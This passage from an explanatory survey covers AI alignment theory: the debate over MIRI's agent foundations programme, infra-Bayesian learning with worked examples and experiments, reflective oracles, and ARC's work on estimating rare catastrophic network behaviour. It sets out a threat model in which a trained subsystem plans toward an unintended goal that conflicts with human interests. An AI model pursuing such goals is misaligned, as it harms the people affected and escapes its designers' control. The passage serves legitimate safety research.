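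His first reason was that he had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the obvious candidates, and both had been available for years. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

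Dewey also suspected that the theory would be hard to connect to real systems. A neural network that predicts its next input could in principle be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail. An approximation can also lose the properties that make Solomonoff induction attractive.

Another reason was that few AI researchers supported the work, and even some who took the risks of AI seriously did not. Dewey recognised that this evidence could mislead. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. But AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI had promoted, such as how to design systems that accept correction, so he doubted that poor communication fully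 explained their lack of support for this work.

The main alternative he had in mind was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach based largely on Christiano's work. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Christiano argued that the system wouldn't need a perfect model of human values, because even a vague understanding is enough to guess that the user doesn't want to be killed. A system whose model was roughly right would also ask questions and avoid manipulating people, which would give them a chance to correct its remaining errors.

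Dewey gave this approach about a 75% chance of being more promising than MIRI's. He conceded that it might be much harder to align a system far more powerful than a human if its rules of reasoning were learned instead of formally specified. Dai added that if overseers forbid a powerful but dangerous technique, their system may lose to a rival whose overseers allow it. He also thought it was too early to compare the two approaches, because Christiano's had received at most a tenth as much public discussion, which gave critics less chance to find its flaws. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, and that many of their problems would eventually arise for MIRI too. For example, Solomonoff induction and logical inductors can be unreliable in much the same ways as machine learning.

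Dewey said he would be more optimistic about MIRI's research if someone successfully applied a complete axiomatic description to an existing AI system, or found significant problems with learning to reason from people. He still wanted someone to fund the research, since few others would, and thought MIRI was already about the right size for it.

### Soares's replies to Dewey

Soares accepted most of Dewey's reconstruction but revised the third step. He thought most serious flaws would probably just stop a system from working, or make it misaligned in ways its developers could easily see. He saw the danger in choices that seem small early on but later make a system extremely difficult to align.

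Soares compared these to a decision the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that copies text without checking its length can overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and attackers still exploit such mistakes. The example shows that a small design choice can be harmful and hard to reverse. It is weaker support for new theory, because storing the length was already a known option. The designers needed to foresee the consequences of their choice, and better foundations for computer science might not have helped them.

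Soares responded to Dewey's point about the track record by arguing that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as favouring simple hypotheses and searching a tree of possible actions. He thought probability theory was a better precedent, since machine learning researchers often use Bayesian arguments to justify or interpret their methods. For instance, penalising large weights in a neural network amounts to assuming beforehand that the weights are probably close to zero. Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in similar ways.

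These two positions are partly compatible, because Dewey was asking for a complete description of a system and Soares for principles that explain parts of one. One reader of Dewey's assessment suggested a comparison with temporal logic, which programmers use to state requirements such as "every process that asks for a file eventually gets it". Temporal logic doesn't describe a program's speed or its menus, but it helps programmers avoid a type of error that is very easy to make. Even so, Soares's precedent doesn't fully resolve Dewey's concern. Bayesian arguments became useful in machine learning because researchers could connect them to methods that worked, and nobody had yet done this for the newer theory.

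### Reasoning that designers didn't write

Jessica Taylor, one of the five researchers who developed logical induction, described MIRI's worry more specifically. She distinguished a system's *top-level reasoning*, which its designers understand as an algorithm, from *subsystem reasoning*, which the top-level algorithm produces and the designers don't understand by default. In AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat top human players at Go, the top level includes a tree search and the procedure for learning from games against itself. The subsystem reasoning is whatever its neural network does to suggest a move.

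Taylor then set out the concern roughly as follows:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future will be good at predicting consequences and planning.
2. Ordinary AI development won't produce good planning at the top level.
3. The planning will therefore happen in a subsystem.
4. A planner that arises in this way will probably have a more or less random goal, which will conflict with human interests.

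MIRI's research was meant to change the second step by finding principles of good reasoning that designers could build in at the top level. Taylor listed other ways the problem might be avoided. People might use limited AI tools and do the planning themselves, or the top-level algorithms might stay in control without any special effort. Christiano's approach was to accept that the planning would take place in a subsystem and look for ways to align it anyway.

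In the discussion that followed, Soares added that the situation would be less worrying if designers had to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable system, because then nobody could build one by accident. But Soares expected that capable systems could come before that understanding.

Researchers can test parts of Taylor's argument by looking inside trained systems. Finding networks that plan towards goals nobody intended would support the third and fourth steps. The argument would be weaker if the goals that emerged were reliably close to the intended ones, or if researchers could read and correct the planning after training. Taylor also acknowledged that nobody had clearly explained why MIRI's topics, such as decision theory, were the best way to study good reasoning. She thought the choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to put into words.

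### Momentum and fitness

Even if designers needed principles of good reasoning, there might be no simple ones to find. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called the view that simple principles exist "realism about rationality". Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* dates the phrase to September 2018. Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise formula, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness, which depends on almost everything about its body and surroundings.

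Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, because human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks. If he was right, there may be no ideal decision theory, and no uniquely correct degree of belief for a reasoner with limited computing power.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that he too thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that this hardly affected the case for studying it. Biologists can't calculate an animal's fitness from a simple formula, yet the theory of evolution explains a great deal. Demski thought MIRI was looking for something like the theory of evolution.

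Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the difference did matter, because engineers can only build one idea on another if each is very precise. Many precise layers let people write "x + y" in Python, or build a search engine, without thinking about the circuits underneath. An imprecise theory can still support conclusions about closely related matters, as when evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But MIRI's theory was at least two steps away from its target, since it would have to support conclusions about machine learning and, through those, about advanced AI.

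Demski answered that biologists have built on fitness, for example in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He also argued that security doesn't require precise predictions. A security engineer needs an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than an exact model of every attacker. Shah replied that those assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory of rationality gives little reason to be confident in them.

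The best evidence on this point would be a theory of reasoning that made accurate predictions about systems it wasn't designed around. Repeated failure to find one would favour Ngo's original view, although few people had looked. Ngo has since changed his mind "dramatically" and now holds a position very close to the realism he criticised.

### Four arguments for the research

By 2020 the two sides did not agree on what their dispute was about. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022), Rice and Manheim separated four arguments that people had been treating as one, each of which requires different evidence.

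The most modest argument is *incidental utility*, which holds that the research has some value for safety but not that it should come first. Dai thought decision theory could help people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures. One useful warning about a real system would be enough to support this argument. Bell and colleagues' results on how reinforcement learners behave in Newcomb-like problems come close to providing one, although their examples were small. The argument would fail if the research mainly helped people build more powerful systems sooner. Dai gave this risk as a reason for no longer working on decision theory.

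MIRI's staff made the *deconfusion* argument most often. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) describes deconfusion as learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense, and gives the example of infinity. A ten-year-old may wonder how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. Today a student can learn the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI hoped to clarify concepts like "optimization" in the same way, even if no exact theory resulted. On this argument, unlike the one from incidental utility, alignment is hopeless without such progress.

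Critics replied that work on machine learning or cognitive psychology could also reduce confusion, and that clearer concepts might still be too imprecise to help. The case for deconfusion would be stronger if people who know the theory avoided design mistakes that equally experienced engineers who don't know it make. It would be weaker if engineers learned to avoid the same mistakes just by working with real systems. Such comparisons are difficult because people usually recognise a confusion only after somebody has cleared it up.

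*Precise specification* is the hope for a theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI system from the ground up. Ngo's doubts apply here, as do Dewey's about whether designers would have the resources to use such a theory. The strongest support would be a capable system built from the theory, with guarantees that still held after the shortcuts needed to run it. Vanessa Kosoy, who did research for MIRI, suggested a less demanding standard, which is a proof about an impractical algorithm plus good reasons to think that a practical one behaves similarly. For example, Q-learning has been proven to converge, and researchers designed deep Q-learning by analogy, without a known proof. A long series of failed attempts would count against precise specification, as would a safe advanced system built in another way.

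The most ambitious argument, *prediction*, requires a theory that can roughly predict what *any* agent will do, including an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim use $P(x)$ to mean "we can understand and predict how system $x$ will act". In their terms, precise specification needs a theory that makes $P(x)$ true for at least one advanced system, while prediction needs a theory that makes it true for every advanced system.

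Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researchers who made this argument, although some critics seemed to attribute it to them. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, did pursue this goal. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which predicts the behaviour of a gas without calculating the path of every molecule. The theory would need some limits, because Rice's theorem (named after the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice) shows that no algorithm can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of every possible program. A good test of the argument would be whether the theory's users can forecast how newly trained networks will behave in unfamiliar situations better than people who rely only on past tests.

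According to Rice and Manheim's summary, the research deserves top priority only if AI safety matters, research on making machine learning safe is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the last three arguments holds. Dewey could therefore accept much of what MIRI believed about the gaps in existing theory and still reject its priorities, because he expected other research to work. Rice and Manheim also found wide agreement that the field should pursue several approaches at once.

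### What MIRI did next

MIRI had already begun to change direction during this debate, starting a new programme alongside agent foundations in 2017. Soares's 2018 update describes an attempt to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce their errors. MIRI wanted the new foundations to be transparent and easier to align. It kept the technical details private, so outsiders couldn't assess them. Soares also reported a solution to the original tiling problem but did not explain it in the update.

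By the end of 2020, Soares had concluded that the project had "largely failed", but in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) he was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. The result is some evidence against precise specification, at least for a small team with only a few years. It is weaker evidence about agent foundations, a separate programme that continued. MIRI considered two pieces of that year's public research especially interesting: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between agent and environment as something to derive instead of assume, and Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism.

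In 2023 MIRI changed its priorities more radically, making its main goal an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It expected to give policy and public communication priority over research. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, announced a new team to work on the technical side of AI regulation.

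MIRI still thought people understood far too little to align smarter-than-human systems, and it had not concluded that the theory was unnecessary, but it no longer expected research to close that gap in understanding soon enough. Soares and Yudkowsky went further, arguing that people should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent and leave alignment to their smarter successors.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the overall choice. She thought research would be MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation. In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote in reply to a forum post by Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

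## Learning when no hypothesis is exactly true (2020–2026)

Infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI picked out in 2020 as especially interesting, is an attempt to do without realizability, the assumption that the truth is among a learner's hypotheses. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on this assumption. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if a learner gives the true environment any positive prior probability, its predictions of what it will observe converge to the correct ones. Without this condition, called a *grain of truth*, a learner can become more and more certain of something false.

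### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, 40% and 80%, which it starts out thinking equally likely. Each head is twice as probable under the 80% hypothesis, and each tail is three times as probable under the 40% hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses with the typical 600 heads and 400 tails, the odds in favour of 40% are

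$$\frac{3^{400}}{2^{600}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{10}$$

The learner now favours the hypothesis that the coin usually lands tails by 17 billion to one. If someone offers the learner even-money bets of a dollar, it will bet on tails every time and lose an average of 20 cents a toss.

The arithmetic is correct. Given enough data, Bayes' rule concentrates belief on whichever hypothesis comes closest to predicting the data, and here that is 40%. The learner's confidence is also a poor guide to how stable its opinion is, because each extra head divides the odds on 40% by six. About one run in ten has 620 heads or more, and at 620 the learner favours the other false hypothesis by 215,000 to one.

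Misspecified learning doesn't always go this badly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) considers a learner that starts with every possible coin bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it gives the next head a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the coin strictly alternates, this settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable summary. But if the coin produces 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the learner ends each long block by giving a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next block, and it never improves.

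### Why an agent can't list its own world

A designer can fix the first example by adding the 60% hypothesis. There is no such easy fix for an agent that is part of its world, because the agent is too small to work with a complete description of a world that includes its own computations.

Predicting oneself also leads to a paradox, since an agent that learned what it was going to do could then do the opposite. Two agents that try to predict each other have a similar problem. If each had a perfect model of the other, each model would contain a perfect model of the agent using it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy described the Bayesian approach as a kind of dogmatism. A Bayesian agent can use only hypotheses simple enough for it to compute, so it is wrongly certain that the world is that simple.

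A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner doesn't always need to simulate the truth to find it. Suppose a learner must work out which of two functions it has been given. Both take a network of points and lines. The first returns the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and the second returns the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But if every pair in a network of $n$ points is joined, the first returns $n$ and the second returns 1, so the learner can tell them apart with a single question.

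The reply was that such cases are contrived. People are very unlikely to find a class of hypotheses that they can write down, that a machine can feasibly learn from, and that includes an exact description of the universe. This seems right for agents in the physical world.

### Making room for agents like oneself

One repair keeps Bayes' rule and enlarges the class of hypotheses until it contains agents like the learner. Game theorists had already met this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game, learn about each other by Bayes' rule, and choose the best response to their beliefs. If each player's beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others actually use (a *grain of truth*), their play comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class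 of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why we can't just add the missing strategies to each agent's hypotheses. If Alice's best strategy isn't among Bob's hypotheses, Bob can add it. This changes his beliefs and therefore his best strategy, which may now be missing from Alice's hypotheses. If she adds it, her best strategy may change too.

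Some small classes avoid this loop. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a chosen round has passed or anyone has defected, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, the best response is also in the class. But the class covers only this game and leaves out most strategies a player might use.

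The first general solution used *reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Given a number $p$ and a program that makes random choices, it answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with a probability above $p$, and "no" if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

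Random answers prevent a contradiction. Take a program that asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly 1/2, where a random answer is allowed. (Logical inductors escape a similar paradox about their own prices.)

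In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, so they supplied one by proving that Bayesian players whose beliefs cover this class approach a Nash equilibrium in any known repeated game.

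If the players don't know the game either, they need to explore more. In *Thompson sampling*, a player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues showed that players who do this come arbitrarily close to best responses, with a probability that approaches 1. These strategies are computable only in the limit.

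Reflective oracles also help with AIXI, Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses exactly describes how it chooses its own actions. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter expected problems when they studied the variant that predicts its own actions. For some sequences of actions, this variant can't even learn that the reward copies the last action. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is no harder to compute than its environments, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because a program can approximate it more easily than anyone has shown to be possible for AIXI. In their view, its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would reason about improving itself.

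### Predicting oneself along with the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, goes further in treating the agent as part of the world. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and a single mixture of these hypotheses predicts both the agent's observations and its actions. The paper constructs a *Reflective Universal Inductor* to use in place of a reflective oracle. This inductor makes consistent predictions about universes whose agents use the same inductor.

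As in Solomonoff's method, shorter descriptions get more weight, which gives agents a reason to expect others to resemble them. Suppose two agents each have a 1,000-bit program. Describing both takes about 2,000 bits if the programs are unrelated, but little more than 1,000 if they share most of their code. Universes with similar agents therefore start with more weight, so an agent's own choice becomes evidence about what the others will choose. Two agents can then cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they believe they are similar enough.

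Even when the truth is among its hypotheses, such an agent may never settle on the best response to its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this happens in some environments, with some programming languages, if the agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The problem is related to the trap that Leike and Hutter found for AIXI, and self-prediction can make the trap worse. An agent may believe that departing from its habits would be a *sign* that it lives in a bad universe, so it never departs from them and never learns whether the belief is true.

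Both constructions also require all the agents to use the same oracle or inductor, which Meulemans and colleagues list as a limitation. Kosoy called reflective oracles "very fragile" for this reason in 2021. People, companies and rival AI systems share no such device. Any approximation on a real computer would probably also lose the grain of truth, because the hypotheses are programs with access to an uncomputable oracle. This repair therefore solves the paradox of agents that predict each other, but a real agent still cannot compute with a hypothesis as detailed as the world.

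### Hypotheses that leave things open

The other repair changes what a hypothesis is. In 1980 the philosopher Isaac Levi represented a state of belief by a *set* of probability distributions, and in 1991 the statistician Peter Walley published what became a standard theory of such *imprecise probabilities*. A *credal set* is a convex set of distributions with no weights assigned to them. Convex means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them.

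For a single event, a credal set is a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. On Walley's betting interpretation, someone with this range will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, and will sell such a ticket for 45 cents or more. Between those prices they may do neither. The Dutch book argument assumes a single price for buying and selling, so it doesn't rule out having separate prices.

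To make decisions, we can value a payoff $f$ by its *lower expectation*, the worst average that any distribution in the set $\Psi$ allows:

$$\underline{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} E_\mu[f]$$

The agent then picks the action with the highest lower expectation. With the range above, a $1 even-money bet on the event has a lower expectation of −40 cents and a bet against it has one of +10 cents, so the agent bets against it.

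Kosoy saw that credal sets could weaken the realizability assumption. Some hypothesis still has to be true, but it doesn't have to describe the whole world. Suppose a world produces an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others follow no computable rule. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to all the bits, but a credal set can contain *every* distribution in which every second bit is 0, which leaves the other bits unconstrained. The learner starts with ordinary prior weights over many such sets, and if the real world fits one of them, the learner can learn this and use it.

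Gelb illustrates the difference with a betting game about two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, who knows the answers and can predict how people will bet, picks one question to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian who sees no connection between his bets and Omega's choice, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round and always bets. But his bets would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can pick a question he gets wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid's credal set allows for every way Omega might choose the question. If she bet, in the worst case she would do as badly as Bob, so she declines.

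A Bayesian who suspected Omega of a trick would also decline, and Bob could learn from his losses if one of his hypotheses were "I am usually wrong in this game". His mistake was to leave that hypothesis out. The advantage of Ingrid's approach is that she didn't have to think of Omega's particular trick.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

The obvious way to update a credal set on new evidence is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. This can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through, as happens in a variant of Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem.

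The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $90. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and gets $90 if the bet is correct.

1. Before the draw, the better plan is to bet on black. Together with the yellow prize, it wins on exactly 60 of the 90 balls, so it is worth $60. Betting on red wins on the red and yellow balls, and there may be no yellow ones, so it guarantees only $30.
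2. The ball turns out not to be yellow. The agent updates each distribution separately. In the worst case for black, the urn has no black balls and the bet is worth nothing. In the worst case for red, it has 60 black balls and the bet is worth $30.
3. So the agent switches to red, although a policy of switching guarantees only $30 from the start.

The mistake is to ignore the prize for yellow. If the urn has no black balls, it has 60 yellow ones, so someone who planned to bet on black would already have had a good chance of winning on yellow.

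Kosoy and Alex Appel solved this in the theory they published online from 2020, starting with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They attach two numbers to each distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and value a payoff $f$ at $\lambda E_\mu[f] + b$. The agent still uses the lowest value in the set. When it observes an event $L$, each pair changes as follows, where $g$ is the payoff the agent is trying to maximize:

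$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)g)\bigr)$$

The first part keeps only the outcomes in which $L$ happened, without scaling their probabilities back up to sum to 1. The second part adds to the offset whatever the agent stood to receive if $L$ had not happened. A final rescaling puts the values on a standard scale and doesn't affect which action is best.

In an urn with $k$ black balls, the offset is the $60 - k$ dollars that the agent expected to receive from yellow. Betting on black is worth $k + (60 - k) = 60$ dollars for every $k$. Betting on red is worth $30 + (60 - k)$ dollars, which falls to 30 when $k$ is 60. The agent therefore still bets on black. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule gives the same results as Bayes' rule.

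Kosoy pointed out in the interview that, as a consequence, how an agent should update depends on its goals and on what it would have done if events had gone differently. In Bayesian theory, by contrast, an agent's beliefs are separate from its goals.

Worst-case planning can also handle predictors without logical counterfactuals. Under the agent's hypothesis, the predictor can make any prediction, but a wrong one leads to infinite utility. If the predictor is reliable, the agent never sees a wrong prediction, so the hypothesis fits everything it observes. Infinite utility can't be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictions will be right, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy and Appel later found a more natural version, in which a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible outcome.

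This method can fail if the prediction concerns a situation that never arises. Suppose the agent can see into the box, and the predictor fills it only if she expects that the agent, seeing it full, would leave the other box behind. If she wrongly expects the agent to take both, the box stays empty and her prediction is never tested. The hypothesis then allows this outcome whatever the agent plans to do. Adding a small amount of random noise solves the problem by making every situation arise occasionally, though Kosoy found this "a little hacky".

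### Guarantees for learners

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved bounds on how quickly agents can learn with hypotheses of this kind, using plain credal sets. On each round the agent acts, nature picks one of the distributions that the true model allows for that action, and the outcome is drawn from it. Nature can pick a different distribution every time, and can even be an adversary who responds to the agent's past behaviour. In one of their examples, a self-driving car can use physics and common driving habits to partly predict how other cars will move, but much still depends on the quirks of individual drivers.

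*Regret* measures how far the agent falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the model $M$:

$$\text{Regret} = T \cdot \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} E_\mu[r] \;-\; E\left[\textstyle\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Suppose the best guarantee under the true model is an average reward of 0.7. An agent that averages 0.65 over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 50. Researchers who study adversarial settings usually compare the agent with the best action in hindsight. That standard is too demanding here, because in some problems of this kind, regret measured this way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

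For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy's bound on the regret after $T$ episodes is about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. Cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one.

The algorithm includes a prediction market, an idea that comes partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis acts as a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor with a true hypothesis would profit whenever the odds were inconsistent with it, so the odds can't be badly wrong for long. With a million hypotheses and each round's error measured from 0 to 1, the total error stays below about 20 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are, whereas the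 theorems about logical inductors give no such figures.

These guarantees are for an algorithm that would be too slow to use. No one yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can also achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

### The first experiments

The first working infra-Bayesian learner appeared in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues made the calculations manageable by storing only the corners of each set, since the worst case always lies at a corner and updating never creates new corners. They tested the learner only on *stateless* problems, in which an action affects the immediate reward but not the situation the learner faces next.

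When its set contained a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one. Aryal and colleagues then gave it a choice between two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out could change on every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average payout rate of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent that started out certain of one particular pair of chances did worse. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have pulled the second arm too.

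The most informative test added a trap. One arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm paid more, but assigned no probabilities to whether the world was "safe" or "risky".

| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
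|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds and far better in safe ones. The infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. The regret figures imply that pulling the trapped arm triggered the trap about 1% of the time, so an agent that initially assumed the world was safe often had no clear warning before the catastrophe.

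The experiment fairly tests robustness to a bad prior, but it provides little evidence about non-realizability because the Bayesian's hypotheses included both kinds of world from the start.

### Too much caution, or too much detail

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave more reward but avoided it on almost every pull. This behavior is the usual objection to worst-case planning, and the objection is serious because almost any real-world action *could* end in disaster.

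The agent's caution depends on which possibilities its designers assign weights to. If they give a prior weight of 1% to the hypothesis that a meteor will destroy everything whatever the agent does, this lowers the value of every action equally and doesn't affect the agent's choice. If they instead put the meteor in an unweighted set with all the other possibilities, every action has the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The theory doesn't determine which possibilities should have weights.

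Learning can also reduce the caution. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, several hypotheses can be true at once, some vaguer than others. An agent with low regret for all of them earns an average reward close to or above the best guarantee given by any true hypothesis. But it learns by trying things out, in a setting where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent always gets another round. When a single trial can lose 1,000, as in the trap experiment, a cautious agent has to avoid this kind of learning.

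It is also unclear how detailed the hypotheses need to be. "Every second bit is 0" is a law with no exceptions, but "a dropped cup falls" fails whenever somebody catches the cup. If a set excludes what actually happens, it is false, and the learner is no better off than a Bayesian without a grain of truth. A set wide enough to cover every exception may be too wide to guarantee anything useful. An infra-Bayesian agent might therefore need hypotheses almost as detailed as the ones that Bayesian agents can't have.

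Appel and Kosoy show that for each of their models, the agent can learn from a much simpler substitute, which suggests that less detail may be enough. In each state, the substitute recommends one action and gives a lower limit on how well it will turn out, without predicting anything about the other actions. If the full model is true then so is the substitute, and an agent with low regret on the substitute also has low regret on the full model. The designers still have to supply a list of states, and the regret bound grows with the number of states. The 2026 experiments had no states, so they don't show whether a manageable list would be enough for a kitchen robot, for example.

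## Theory for trained neural networks (2022–2026)

The designers of an infra-Bayesian agent have to write down its hypotheses, but nobody does this for a modern neural network. Engineers choose an architecture and a training method, and training sets billions of numerical *weights*. Since 2022, several groups have looked for theory that applies to these networks. Some start from a network's weights, some from its behaviour, and some from the process that trained it.

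### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to estimate facts about a network's behaviour from its weights, without waiting for the behaviour to occur. One such fact is how often the network would do something catastrophic.

Proving things about a large network is usually infeasible, so ARC looked at how mathematicians estimate quantities they can't calculate. Mathematicians often assume that quantities are unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise, and then revise the estimate. ARC's 2022 paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* proposed making this habit precise.

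Twin primes are a good example. A number near $n$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln n$. If $n$ and $n+2$ were prime independently, there would be about 6,250 pairs of twin primes below a million. But if $n$ is an odd prime then $n+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 12,500. Allowing for division by 3 lowers it to about 9,400, and allowing for all the other primes gives about 8,250. None of these steps is a proof, but the last estimate is within 1% of the true number, 8,169.

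A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to unproved statements, but with no guarantee of when those probabilities will become good. ARC wants an estimate of a particular quantity, using a known amount of computation.

### The matching sampling principle

Running a network on random inputs and counting how often it misbehaves is a poor way to study rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that calls an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$, and seeing one would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs, and multiply them.

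ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that understanding a network's structure always allows an estimate at least as good as sampling. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is a context and $x$ is a random input. For every architecture there should be an estimator $G$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ not much longer than $\theta$ itself, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

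- $G$ takes about as long as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, or less.
- On average over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than that many samples would give:

$$E_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, E_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr]$$

- $G$ is *mechanistic*.

The contexts are there to prevent cheating. With only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply state it.

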